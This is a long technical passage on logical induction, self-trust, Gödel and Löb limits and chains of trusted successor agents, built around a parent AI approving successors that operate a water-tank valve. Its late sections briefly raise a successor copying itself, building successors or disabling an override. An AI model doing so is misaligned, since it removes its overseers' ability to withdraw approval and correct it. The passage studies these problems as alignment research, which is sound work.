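This follows from provability induction. Each of these sentences is true, and a finite check confirms it, so PA proves it. Each is also easy to write down, because it describes f(n) instead of writing the number out. Even if f(n) is a tower of n exponents, a logical inductor comes to expect by day n that no contradiction of that length exists.

The same holds for any other consistent theory that a program can list, including theories stronger than PA. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this alone is not impressive, because anyone who assumes that theories are consistent until proven otherwise does equally well. But that person also keeps believing that an inconsistent theory is consistent until a contradiction is found. If an efficient program lists inconsistent theories, the probability a logical inductor assigns on day n to the nth theory being inconsistent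 tends to 1 as n grows, however long that theory's shortest contradiction is.

Suppose a setting of the water tank is safe but PA cannot prove it. For every computable f, the probability the reasoner assigns on day n to the tank overflowing within f(n) steps tends to 0, so it becomes confident that the tank will not overflow before any deadline it can compute. But the probability it assigns to the tank ever overflowing stays above a fixed positive number, so its confidence that the setting is safe never approaches certainty.

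### Knowing today's probabilities

The exact reflection schema made a reasoner certain of every open interval that contained its final probability. A logical inductor has approximate knowledge of its probabilities on the day it holds them. Let φ₁, φ₂, ... be an efficiently listed sequence of sentences, and let aₙ and bₙ be bounds that an efficient program can obtain continuously from the prices. Let δₙ be any efficiently computable sequence of positive rational numbers that tends to 0. Then there are positive numbers εₙ, also tending to 0, such that for every n:

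- if aₙ + δₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) is at most aₙ − δₙ or at least bₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ.

If the bounds are always 0.7 and 0.8, the reasoner eventually knows whether today's probability is between them, unless it is very close to 0.7 or 0.8. The theorem does not cover these borderline cases.

Let χₙ be a sentence like the liar, which PA proves equivalent to "Pₙ(χₙ) < 0.8". Then its price, Pₙ(χₙ), tends to 0.8. If the price were below 0.79 on infinitely many days, the sentences for those days would be true, and a trader could profit by buying them. If it were above 0.81 on infinitely many days, the sentences for those days would be false, and a trader could profit by selling them.

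If a trader bought below 0.8 and sold at or above it, the algorithm would have no workable price, so the criterion allows only continuous orders. As n grows, the price comes so close to 0.8 that efficient traders cannot predict whether it will be above or below 0.8.

Each χₙ is a decidable sentence. Calculating Pₙ(χₙ) settles whether χₙ is true, and later prices of χₙ tend to 0 or 1. A reflective oracle has to answer a self-contradicting program with a fair coin toss, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also explains. A logical inductor does not need to randomize, because efficient traders cannot predict the last digits of its prices.

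### Expecting no change

The next theorems concern a later day m = f(n) for each day n, where f is a function such as f(n) = 2ⁿ. The function must be easy enough to compute that a trader can recognise day m when it comes.

We also need expected values. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, Eₙ(X) is the average of the n probabilities Pₙ("X > 0"), Pₙ("X > 1/n"), ..., Pₙ("X > (n − 1)/n"). *No expected net update* then states that, for every efficiently listed sequence of sentences,

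Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ("Pₘ(φₙ)") tends to 0.

So the reasoner does not settle into thinking "this is unlikely, but tomorrow I will think it likely". If it expects to raise its probability later, it raises it now. The same holds for expected values, and when the reasoner considers its present beliefs instead of its later ones. A logical inductor therefore approximately satisfies Christiano's weaker substitute for the reflection schema while still revising its beliefs. If PA plus Con(PA) can prove the theorem about the algorithm, which seems likely, the inductor also gives this principle a positive probability, as Christiano wanted.

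However, a reasoner could satisfy this principle without trusting its later self at all. Suppose it thinks its later probability for φ is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.05, but that φ has a 5% chance of being true in the first case and a 95% chance in the second. Its present probability for φ and its expectation of the later one are both 0.5, but it thinks its later opinion has a 95% chance of favoring the wrong answer.

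### Self-trust

The self-trust theorem excludes such a reasoner. Informally, it says that

Pₙ(φₙ, given that Pₘ(φₙ) > p) is at least about p.

The exact version replaces "Pₘ(φₙ) > p" by a gradual test w. Its value is 0 if Pₘ(φₙ) is at most p, 1 if Pₘ(φₙ) is more than p + δₙ, and in between it rises in a straight line. Let 1(φₙ) be the quantity that is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. The theorem then says that any amount by which

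Eₙ("1(φₙ) · w") falls short of p · Eₙ("w")

tends to 0. The threshold p may also vary with n, as long as an efficient program can obtain it continuously from the prices.

For example, suppose the reasoner gives a 40% chance that its later price for φ will be 0.95, and a 60% chance that it will be 0.2. By no expected net update, its present price should be about 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.5. Now consider two tickets:

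- Ticket A pays $1 if the later price exceeds 0.9 and φ is true.
- Ticket B pays $1 if the later price exceeds 0.9, whether or not φ is true.

Ticket B costs 40 cents today. Self-trust with p = 0.9 requires ticket A to cost at least about 0.9 × 40 = 36 cents. Suppose it costs only 30 cents. A trader buys one A and sells nine tenths of a B. If the later price of φ exceeds 0.9, the trader also sells one share of φ at that price. The amounts below are in cents.

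| | Later price 0.2 | Later price 0.95, φ true | Later price 0.95, φ false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying A today | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Selling nine tenths of B today | +36 | +36 | +36 |
| Selling one share of φ later | 0 | +95 | +95 |
| Payment received on A | 0 | +100 | 0 |
| Payment owed on the share of φ | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| Payment owed on B | 0 | −90 | −90 |
| Total | +6 | +11 | +11 |

The trader gains at least 6 cents whatever happens. If the reasoner made this kind of mistake on infinitely many days, the trader could repeat the trade forever, opening each new position only after the theorem prover had settled the previous one. So a logical inductor eventually stops making the mistake.

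The trade depends on the later price being the reasoner's own. If ticket A was too cheap today, the trader can sell φ to the same reasoner tomorrow for more than 90 cents.

The table uses a sharp threshold at 0.9. A trader cannot use one, because its later sale would have to jump from no shares to a whole share as the price crossed 0.9. With the gradual test, the tickets pay a fraction when the price is just above 0.9, and the trader sells the same fraction of a share.

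A sharp threshold would also make the theorem false. Let φₙ be equivalent to "Pₘ(φₙ) < 0.5". If the later probability is at least 0.5, φₙ is false, so the reasoner should not defer to that probability. The reasoner indeed assigns "φₙ is true and Pₘ(φₙ) ≥ 0.5" a probability that tends to 0. But if it learns only that the later probability will be extremely close to 0.5, its own probability is also about 0.5. The reasoner therefore trusts its later beliefs except where it can see that they will involve a paradox.

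The "given that" in the informal version refers to a conditional probability, but the theorem limits the error in a product. To get the conditional probability, we have to divide the product by Eₙ("w"). If the reasoner thinks its later probability is very unlikely to exceed p, Eₙ("w") is small, and dividing by it can turn a small error in the product into a large error in the conditional probability.

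### Why the reasoner cannot skip to the end

*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows that no reasoner that states the same probabilities every day can meet the logical induction criterion. P∞ therefore fails to meet it, even though P∞ is coherent and Pₙ need not be.

The proof uses a tree of sentences. Level k has 2ᵏ sentences, and in every plausible world exactly one of them is true. Each sentence splits into two at the next level. For example, the sentences at level k could describe the first k digits of an unknown endless string of zeros and ones. PA also has such a tree, made of undecidable sentences that refer to themselves.

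A trader moves through the tree, each day selling the shares it holds for what it paid, since prices never change, and buying $1 worth of the next sentence. It never risks more than $1. But the prices at level k add up to 1, so at level 20 some sentence costs less than one millionth of a dollar, and $1 buys more than a million shares. If we always follow the cheaper branch, we get a single world in which the value of the trader's holdings has no upper limit.

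A logical inductor can make this trader lose money by pricing a sentence high on the day the trader buys it and lower on the day the trader sells it. The inductor's resistance to traders thus comes partly from how its prices change as they approach the limit.

The post takes this as a sign that the criterion is too strong. The trader makes its fortune only in a world that no program can describe, and even there it is $1 down on most days. One suggested remedy is to count a trader as successful only if its value tends to infinity, not if it merely reaches ever higher peaks. But a commenter sketches an argument that no constant distribution would satisfy this weaker criterion either. For each n, the trader would spend 2⁻ⁿ dollars on the conjunction of n sentences, chosen so that the conjunction costs at most 2⁻ⁿ. It would then own at least one share of every conjunction, and these shares would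 be worth an infinite amount if all the sentences were true.

A logical inductor learns to describe each day's probabilities, but its limit P∞ does not satisfy the exact reflection schema for its own definition. If it did, then by the same argument as for D, it would give probability 0 to the true statement that it is coherent and satisfies the schema. That would contradict non-dogmatism, which allows probability 0 only for sentences that PA refutes, because PA is sound and so refutes no true sentence.

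### Updating on theorems by Bayes' rule

A more traditional reasoner would start with a computable prior and condition on each theorem as it appears. This has some appeal for self-trust, since the reasoner changes its mind only in ways its earlier self would endorse. But, as we have seen, someone can manipulate such a reasoner by choosing which theorems to show it. Abram Demski's post *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows how extensive this manipulation can be.

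Suppose that a program calculates the prior exactly, and that the prior obeys propositional logic and gives no theorem of PA probability 0. Let φ be any sentence with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Then some sequence of theorems drives φ's probability as low as we like, and another drives it as high as we like. Demski credits the following proof mainly to Scott Garrabrant.

1. There is a theorem ψ whose probability given φ is at most 1/2. If there were none, every theorem would have a probability above 1/2 given φ, and every sentence that PA refutes would have one below 1/2. A program could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is known to be impossible.
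2. Show the reasoner the sentence "φ implies ψ", which is a theorem because ψ is.
3. This rules out the case "φ and not ψ", which accounted for at least half of φ's probability. It rules out nothing in which φ is false. So the odds on φ fall by at least half.

After ten such theorems, a probability of 1/2 has dropped below 1/1000. To raise it again, we do the same to "not φ". For some sentences that PA does not decide, the probability can keep swinging forever. If PA does prove φ, the reasoner can still become almost certain that φ is false before the proof appears. Conditioning on "PA proves ψ" instead of on ψ does not prevent this. Even without an adversary, a reasoner could mislead itself by looking for proofs in an unfortunate order.

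The reasoner's mistake is to ignore how its information was selected. If a friend shows you only red balls from a box, your conclusion should depend on whether they are choosing the colour. Sam Eisenstat's prior, described in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, therefore includes a model of how the theorems arrive. It draws sentences at random from a distribution μ that gives every sentence some chance, rejects contradictory ones, and treats the rest as nature's announcements. When a theorem ψ arrives as the nth announcement, the reasoner conditions on the event "the nth announcement is ψ", not just on ψ.

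As long as the announcements have not settled φ, nature might draw either φ or "not φ" next, so the probability of φ is at least μ(φ) and at most 1 − μ(not φ). If each has a 1/1000 chance of being drawn, the probability of φ stays between 0.001 and 0.999 until φ is settled, however the theorems are selected.

The probability of φ also converges. For any margin of error, only finitely many of the sentences that are never decided have much influence on this probability. After enough announcements, further ones reveal nothing new about how those sentences are logically related, and the probability of φ then stays within the margin. The limit depends only on which sentences nature eventually announces, not on their order. If these are the theorems of PA, the limit is coherent over PA.

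This Bayesian reasoner converges, but it has a false belief about its own future probabilities. It expects every sentence to be decided eventually, so it expects all its probabilities to end at 0 or 1. If it learns only theorems of PA, its probability for Con(PA) settles between 0 and 1. A logical inductor does not rely on such a model. Its prices converge for every computable order of theorems, because a trader could profit if they kept swinging forever.

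### What the theorems do not guarantee

None of the theorems about logical inductors guarantees anything about a particular day. If we set all of a logical inductor's probabilities to 0 on day 23, or on each of the first million days, the result is still a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited profit from finitely many bad days.

Nor can we compute how long to wait. Suppose a program could calculate, for every sentence φ and every ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if PA proves φ. We could then find out whether PA proves any given sentence by running two searches at once:

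- The first looks for a proof of φ.
- The second looks for a whole number b and a day, later than the one calculated for ε = 1/b, on which the price of φ is 1 − 1/b or less.

If PA proves φ, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If PA does not prove φ, non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price below 1, so the second search succeeds. Running both searches would therefore decide which sentences PA proves, which no program can do.

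We can, however, compute a bound on how often the algorithm makes a given kind of mistake. The pool gains less than $1 and the other budgeted traders lose at most $2 in total, so the kth trader with budget b gains less than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. If the tenth trader on the list needs a budget of $1 and earns 10 cents from each mistake, the algorithm can make this mistake at most about 61,000 times after day 10. We still don't know when the last mistake will occur, just as we don't for a guesser with a computable bound on its mind changes.

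The self-trust theorem also does not extend to trust in other reasoners, even other logical inductors. The trader in the table could sell φ later at a price above 90 cents because the reasoner had to buy at its own price. If another reasoner had set the later price, the first would not have to buy at it, and the argument would fail.

Another reasoner may also know things that this one does not. The post *the set of logical inductors is not convex* starts with any logical inductor P over PA and the sentences φₙ equivalent to "Pₙ(φₙ) < 1/2". It then builds a second logical inductor, P′, by the same algorithm but with traders that have enough time to calculate Pₙ(φₙ). On day n, P gives φₙ a probability of about 1/2, while P′ learns to give it a probability near 1 when it is true and near 0 when it is false. The average of the two is not a logical inductor, because its price for φₙ is about 3/4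 when φₙ is true and about 1/4 when it is false, so a trader can profit by buying at the high price and selling at the low one.

A logical inductor can still learn to trust another reasoner from its record. If an efficient program keeps producing only theorems of PA, then by provability induction the probability the inductor assigns to each new theorem on the day it appears tends to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them. But a parent cannot know in advance that a new successor will produce only theorems, and the result does not cover a successor that never stops making occasional mistakes.

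Finally, the theorems don't ensure sensible beliefs about actions that the agent is unlikely to take. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.001 to choosing a certain setting for the water tank. An error of 0.001 in its probability for "I choose this setting and the tank overflows" is small by the standard of the theorems, but it can change the conditional probability of an overflow from 0 to 1. If the agent gives the choice probability 0, the definition that Garrabrant and colleagues use sets every probability conditional on that choice to 1, including those of both "the tank overflows" and "the tank does not overflow". If the agent never chooses this setting, bets that depend on the choice never test these conditional probabilities.

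## What a successor can rely on before the guesses settle

The theorems about logical inductors guarantee nothing about any particular day, but a successor that controls a valve has to choose its setting on a particular day. The parent would therefore like the successor's current beliefs to be true already:

for every stage s and every sentence φ, if the successor accepts φ at stage s, then φ is true.

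In general, a guesser that revises its answers fails this condition. For example, the guesser that accepts each Π1 sentence until it finds a counterexample accepts the false sentence "n² + n + 41 is always prime" from stage 0 to stage 39.

A more cautious design can meet the condition, but it loses the advantage of revising. Suppose a successor met the condition and also ended up accepting every true Π1 sentence. A program could run the successor and print every Π1 sentence it accepts at any stage. The program would list exactly the true Π1 sentences, which would let us solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So everything that a never-wrong successor accepts is a theorem of some sound theory whose theorems a program can list.

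We derive this result and those below from the definitions, except where we name a source for them.

### Approving a theory until it fails

Suppose a parent receives proposals for successors, each with a theory in which the successor will look for proofs. The parent accepts "this theory is consistent" until it finds a contradiction in the theory. In the limit, it approves exactly the consistent theories. At stage s, it also approves every inconsistent theory in which it has not yet found a contradiction.

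Suppose there are five proposed theories, each PA plus one extra axiom. At stage s, the parent checks the sth candidate proof from each theory. If the extra axiom is a claim about every number n, the parent also tests it for n = s. If the test fails, the theory is inconsistent, because PA can repeat the calculation.

| Extra axiom | Stage at which the parent finds a contradiction |
|---|---|
| PA is consistent | Never |
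| n² + n + 41 is always odd | Never |
| n² + n + 41 is always prime | 40 |
| Pólya's conjecture | 906,150,257 |
| Mertens's conjecture | Unknown |

In 1919, Pólya conjectured that for every n from 2 on, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Brian Haselgrove disproved the conjecture in 1958, and Minoru Tanaka found in 1980 that it first fails at n = 906,150,257.

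Mertens's conjecture is that, among the numbers up to n with no repeated prime factor, the count with an even number of prime factors and the count with an odd number always differ by less than √n. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved in 1985 that this fails for some n, but their proof does not identify a specific n, and a later computer search up to 10¹⁶ found none.

Up to stage 39, the parent approves all five theories and is wrong about three. From stage 40 it approves four and is wrong about two. From stage 906,150,257 it approves three and is wrong about one, and it still approves all three at stage 10¹⁶. Someone who had read Odlyzko and te Riele's proof would immediately reject the one it is wrong about, so a better search can save a lot of time on particular theories.

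A wrong approval can do harm before the contradiction appears. As an artificial example, suppose that one setting of the valve makes the tank overflow at the first step n for which Pólya's conjecture fails. A successor whose theory includes Pólya's conjecture can prove in a few lines, without deriving a contradiction, that this setting is safe. If the tank takes one step per second and the parent tests one number per second, the parent withdraws its approval almost 29 years later, in the same second that the tank overflows. A parent that tested a million numbers per second would withdraw it after only 15 minutes.

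A faster parent still makes mistakes at every stage. For any stage s and any N greater than s, PA plus the axiom "the program that counts to N and then halts never halts" is inconsistent, but a parent that runs the program one step per stage still approves this theory at stage s.

### Nothing announces the last change

No program can calculate, for every theory, how long the parent should wait for its guess about the theory's consistency to become final. As we have seen, a question is decidable if a program can calculate a stage by which the guess has settled, which Putnam calls a "modulus of convergence". But consistency is not decidable, because PA plus "program p never halts" is consistent exactly when p never halts.

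Only finitely many of these theories have an extra axiom of at most 200 symbols, so there is a last stage at which the parent withdraws its approval of one of them. The same is true for any other length limit, but no computable function of the limit bounds that last stage from above.

The parent might settle for less. Instead of knowing the waiting time in advance, it could use a warning light that comes on at some point during the run. Suppose the light satisfies two conditions:

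- Once it is on, the guess never changes again.
- It comes on eventually for every question.

If a program could signal when the guesser had settled on its final answer, we could run the guesser until the signal came and read off the answer. The question would then be decidable, so no program can give such a signal for an undecidable question.

Allowing a small chance of error does not help. Suppose the light uses coin tosses, eventually comes on with probability 1, and for each question has at least a 99% chance of coming on when the guess is final. We can simulate every possible sequence of tosses and add up the probabilities that the light comes on at "yes" and at "no" until one total exceeds 50%. That answer must be correct, so we would again have a decision procedure.

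If we drop the second condition, the light can be reliable but must stay off forever for infinitely many questions. If it stayed off for only finitely many, we could store their answers and use the light for the rest.

It can be impossible to tell when a guesser has changed its answer for the last time, even when its final answer is obvious. Suppose a guesser says "yes" about program p at stage s if p halts at exactly step s, and "no" otherwise. It settles on "no" for every program. A light that reliably came on after the guesser's last change would solve the halting problem, because once it came on, p would either have halted already or never halt. So a parent may know what a successor will eventually conclude without being able to tell when the successor has settled on it.

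The parent can also use trial and error to guess whether its guess about x has settled. "The guess about x never changes after stage s" is a Π1 sentence, so the parent can accept it until it sees a change. This second guess changes at most once, but if the sentence is true, the procedure gives no sign that the second guess is final either.

### What the parent can check

A successor can give the parent evidence along with a verdict, and the parent can check the evidence without trusting the successor. The class of the claim determines what the parent may then rely on.

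| The successor's verdict | Evidence it can provide | What the parent can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| "The tank is dry at step 50" (checkable) | The calculation | The verdict |
| "The tank overflows at some step" (Σ1) | The step at which it overflows | The verdict |
| "The tank never overflows" (Π1) | A simulation of the first s steps | No overflow in the first s steps |
| "It is false that the tank never overflows" | The step at which it overflows | The verdict |
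| A verdict that can change at most k times | A record of k changes, with a proof of the bound | The verdict |
| "The program answers every request" (Π2) | The answers so far | Those answers |
| "From some step on, the program prints nothing more" (Σ2) | The output so far | That output |

The claim that a guesser never changes its answer more than k times is Π1, so no record of past changes can establish it. The parent has to prove the bound from the guesser's design. For example, the guess about "the program prints exactly one line" changes at most twice, so the parent can rely on it after the second change but not after only one.

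Calculation alone never settles a Π2 or Σ2 sentence. A program that has answered a million requests may never answer the next one, and a program that has not yet answered request 17 may still do so. A proof can settle such a sentence, but only if the parent already trusts the theory the proof uses.

The table also suggests replacing a claim the parent cannot check with one it can. "The tank never overflows" is Π1, but the parent can check "the tank does not overflow in the next h steps" by simulating those steps before it gives permission. If each step is one second and the simulation runs 100 times faster than the tank, checking one day ahead takes 864 seconds.

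Repeated permissions of this kind are not enough, because each day's setting might be safe for that day and still leave the tank so full that no setting is safe the next morning. The parent also needs a way to stop. Suppose PA proves that closing the valve is safe whenever the water is below a certain mark. The parent can then simulate the next h steps to check that the water stays below the mark, renew the permission before it expires, and close the valve if a check fails or takes too long. If the simulation is accurate, the tank never overflows, even though nobody has proved that any of the successor's settings is safe forever.

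A horizon can also be enough for an agent that cares less about the distant future. Suppose each step is worth between 0 and 1 and is weighted 1% less than the one before. The total is then at most 100, and everything after the first 1,000 steps contributes at most 0.0043.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) uses discounting to turn a comparison of two infinite futures into a Π1 sentence. The comparison is whether an action is at least as good as a default policy. This is true exactly when, for all T and T′, the action's value up to step T, plus the highest possible value of all later steps, is at least the default's value up to step T′. If the relevant quantities are rational and computable, we can check each instance, though not the whole comparison. An agent therefore needs to trust only Π1 theorems to rely on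 the comparison.

### Acting only on a proof that the guess is final

If the parent has to check everything, there is little point in building a faster successor. The parent might instead approve in advance a rule that lets the successor act on a guess only after it has proved that the guess will never change.

Let Final(x, s) be the Π1 sentence "the guess about x never changes after stage s", and let T be the successor's theory, which contains PA and which a program can list. The successor acts on its guess about x at stage s only if it finds a proof of Final(x, s) in T, called a *stability certificate*. If T is consistent, every stability certificate is correct, because a consistent theory that contains PA proves no false Π1 sentence. A search that found certificates in all but finitely many cases would therefore decide the question, so for an undecidable question the successor must wait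 forever in infinitely many cases.

To approve the rule, the parent needs the following principle:

for every x and s, if T proves Final(x, s), then Final(x, s).

Suppose that the parent also reasons in T and that T proves this principle.

1. Take a case in which the guesser has already changed its mind. For the theory with the axiom "n² + n + 41 is always prime", the guess changes at stage 40. So Final(x, 0) is false for this question x, and T proves "not Final(x, 0)" by repeating the calculation.
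2. By the principle, T then proves "T does not prove Final(x, 0)".
3. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, and T can prove this fact. So T proves that if T is inconsistent, then T proves Final(x, 0).
4. From steps 2 and 3, T proves Con(T). By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T is inconsistent.

A consistent parent therefore cannot approve the rule in its own theory. The argument needs only one case in which the guesser visibly changed its guess, so the obstacle does not depend on how complicated the guesser is. Conversely, PA plus Con(T) proves the principle. Approving stability certificates therefore requires exactly Con(T), which the parent in our example accepts until it finds a contradiction.

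The successor cannot certify that sentence either. Suppose the current guess about T is "consistent". PA proves that "this guess is final" is equivalent to "T is consistent", since the search would find any contradiction in T. So T certifies the guess only if T proves Con(T), which happens only if T is inconsistent. A certificate in T for "T is consistent" therefore gives the parent a reason to reject the successor.

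Feferman's reasoner still faces the obstacle, because its reflection principle covers only stable proofs, and nobody can tell that a proof is stable just by waiting.

The obstacle disappears if the parent sees each certificate before the successor acts. A parent that reasons in T can accept a T-proof of Final(x, s) directly, without a general principle that what T proves is true. But the parent must then be involved in every decision.

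Soares's suggester-verifier agents follow a similar rule, using a fallback policy whenever they lack a valid proof. The fallback can be as simple as doing nothing, which Fallenstein and Soares consider unlikely to destroy the world.

The consequences of a failure to approve depend on the fallback. In the procrastination paradox, an agent that cannot justify leaving the button to its successor presses the button itself. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, solves the procrastination paradox. If the fallback is harmful, failing to approve has no such benefit. Rules that use a fallback also require only that an action be good enough. According to *Embedded Agency*, existing results on trusting a future self apply only to limited decision procedures of this sort, such as those that aim for a threshold of acceptability.

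In the recent *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes requiring a proof for each change a program makes to itself. Amin argues that progress in verification and large language models makes self-modifying programs worth revisiting, and that proofs could establish properties of a system even while it modifies itself. If the proof checker and its theory T stay fixed, the system can check each proof immediately. If a change replaces the checker with another that uses T, trusting the new checker's later approvals requires the principle that T cannot prove.

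### Mistakes that can be undone

The case for acting on provisional answers rests on Putnam's point that there are only finitely many mistakes about each question. Godziszewski likewise considers relying on a proof search a good strategy, even while its answer may still change.

The argument is strong when errors are cheap to correct. Suppose withdrawing an approval costs $100 and undoes all the damage. The parent changes its mind about each theory at most once, so approving Pólya's theory by mistake costs $100, however long the mistake lasts. But if the wrong successor loses $1 at every stage until the parent removes it, the loss is over $900 million. A bound on mind changes limits how many corrections the parent makes, but not the damage that builds up before a correction.

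The guarantee also covers only one question at a time. Suppose someone proposes a new theory on each day n, consisting of PA plus the axiom "the program that counts to 2n and then halts never halts". Suppose also that the parent runs each program one step per day from day 1. The parent approves each theory on the day it arrives and withdraws approval on day 2n, so it makes one mistake about each theory and infinitely many altogether. A logical inductor would come to distrust new theories in such a sequence, but it has no computable deadline for doing so.

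The strongest objection concerns irreversible acts. When the parent performs one, only its guess at that moment matters. Any program that eventually approves or rejects each theory irrevocably must be wrong about infinitely many theories. If it made only finitely many errors, we could correct them by hand and so decide consistency, which is impossible. Waiting longer before each decision can reduce the damage in particular cases, but no computable waiting time removes it.

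A parent can avoid irrevocable errors only if it is allowed to wait forever. It can safely make its rejections irrevocable, because it has found a contradiction in each case. It can make an approval irrevocable when it has a proof of consistency from a theory it already trusts. All other approvals must remain provisional.

This policy works only if the parent can wait safely. If the tank is already filling and only the successor can operate the valve in time, postponing the decision has the same effect as rejecting the successor. The parent then has to choose between two irreversible acts, so the result about irrevocable decisions applies.

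The right to cancel an approval keeps it provisional only if someone continues to search for contradictions and can take back the valve. The successor's actions must also be reversible, since cancelling its approval after the tank has overflowed does not remove the water. If the successor can build further successors, copy itself or disable the override, the parent should treat the approval as irreversible, even if it is formally temporary.

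### What a chain of successors adds

When a successor approves successors of its own, one mistake can spread. An inconsistent theory proves that every further successor is safe, so approvals based on it carry no information. If the original parent stops searching after handing over control, the line may have no member left that can discover the error.

If a program can list the theories of all generations, "every theory in the line is consistent" is a Π1 sentence, just like the claim that a single theory is consistent. A guesser can accept it while searching all the theories for a contradiction, and change its guess at most once, if it finds one. "From some generation on, every theory is consistent" is harder. It is a Σ2 sentence, and no guesser settles on the correct answer for all Σ2 sentences.

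Each generation could instead try to prove that the next is trustworthy. A sequence that begins with a strong theory and weakens it at every step will end. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that starts seven levels above ZFC and can justify only seven rewrites. But some sequences of sound theories never end, as Fallenstein reports in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, from work with Paul Christiano. Fallenstein and Soares use a version in which each theory proves that the Π1 theorems of the next are true, which is enough for claims such as "up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world" for every ℓ.

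We can see how an endless line is possible by building one. Let PA₀ be PA, and let PAⱼ₊₁ be PAⱼ plus the axiom Con(PAⱼ). Assume that ZFC is consistent, and let Tₙ be PA plus the following axiom:

If candidate proof number K is the first to derive a contradiction in ZFC, and K > n, then PA_{K−n} is consistent.

No such K exists, so the axiom is true but is not about any particular theory. In Tₙ, we can check the first n + 1 candidate proofs and verify that none of them proves a contradiction in ZFC.

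- **ZFC has a contradiction at some later K.** PA can confirm this K, so Tₙ₊₁ amounts to PA plus the consistency of PA with subscript K − n − 1. The theory one step further up the ladder, with subscript K − n, contains all of this, and the axiom of Tₙ says that it is consistent.
- **ZFC has no contradiction.** ZFC proves that every theory on the ladder is consistent, so it proves the axiom of Tₙ₊₁. Since ZFC is consistent, Tₙ₊₁ is too.

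In both cases Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. The sequence of theories resembles a descent from a height K that nobody can name, since K would have to be larger than any number we could ever check.

However, the founder of the line cannot prove in PA that the whole arrangement works. Let T₀, T₁, T₂, ... be any computable sequence of theories such that PA proves that every Tₙ both contains PA and proves Con(Tₙ₊₁). Let ι be the sentence "every Tₙ is inconsistent".

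1. Reason in PA, and suppose that PA proves ι. Then each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. But Tₙ also proves Con(Tₙ₊₁), so Tₙ is inconsistent. Since this holds for every n, ι is true.
2. PA has therefore proved "if □ι, then ι". By Löb's theorem, PA proves ι. Since PA is sound, all the theories really are inconsistent.

So if a line is consistent, no general proof can show that all the proofs linking its generations exist. In the line built from ZFC, generation n has to check n + 1 candidate proofs before it can approve the next generation, and PA cannot prove that these checks will always succeed. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) credits Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay with the result that every computable line of this kind is highly non-uniform.

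A parent that wants more than consistency from its descendants soon reaches a limit. Suppose a program lists an infinite sequence of theories Tₙ, each of which contains PA and proves that the next is Σ2-sound. Suppose also that agent n presses a button unless Tₙ proves that some later agent will press it.

1. Reason in Tₙ. Either agent n + 1 presses the button, or Tₙ₊₁ proves that a later agent does.
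2. In the second case a later agent does press it, because "some later agent presses the button" is a Σ2 sentence under this rule, and Tₙ₊₁ is Σ2-sound.
3. So Tₙ proves that some agent after n presses the button, and agent n does not press it.
4. This holds for every n, so nobody ever presses the button, and every theory in the line has proved a false Σ2 sentence.

Therefore, no such line can consist of Σ2-sound theories. Łełyk and Walsh state this result for sufficiently strong theories in general. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a related theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If each theory in an infinite series extending PA proves that the next is fully sound, then none of the theories is true of the ordinary natural numbers.

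Trust in Σ1 claims is possible within this limit. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) gives a theorem that there is a computable sequence of Σ1-sound theories, each of which proves that the next is Σ1-sound. If each agent uses one of these theories and its successor uses the next, the agent can accept its successor's proof that some search will succeed, although no agent can prove its own theory Σ1-sound.

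These results are about lines that a program can list. A parent that works by trial and error might instead find each successor's theory only in the limit, after rejecting provisional choices. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* asked whether there is a limit-computable line of Σ2-sound theories, each proving the Σ2-soundness of the next. Łełyk and Walsh study a general version of the question and find that the answer depends partly on how the line is presented. For such a parent, the description of the line may therefore matter as well as the theories in it.
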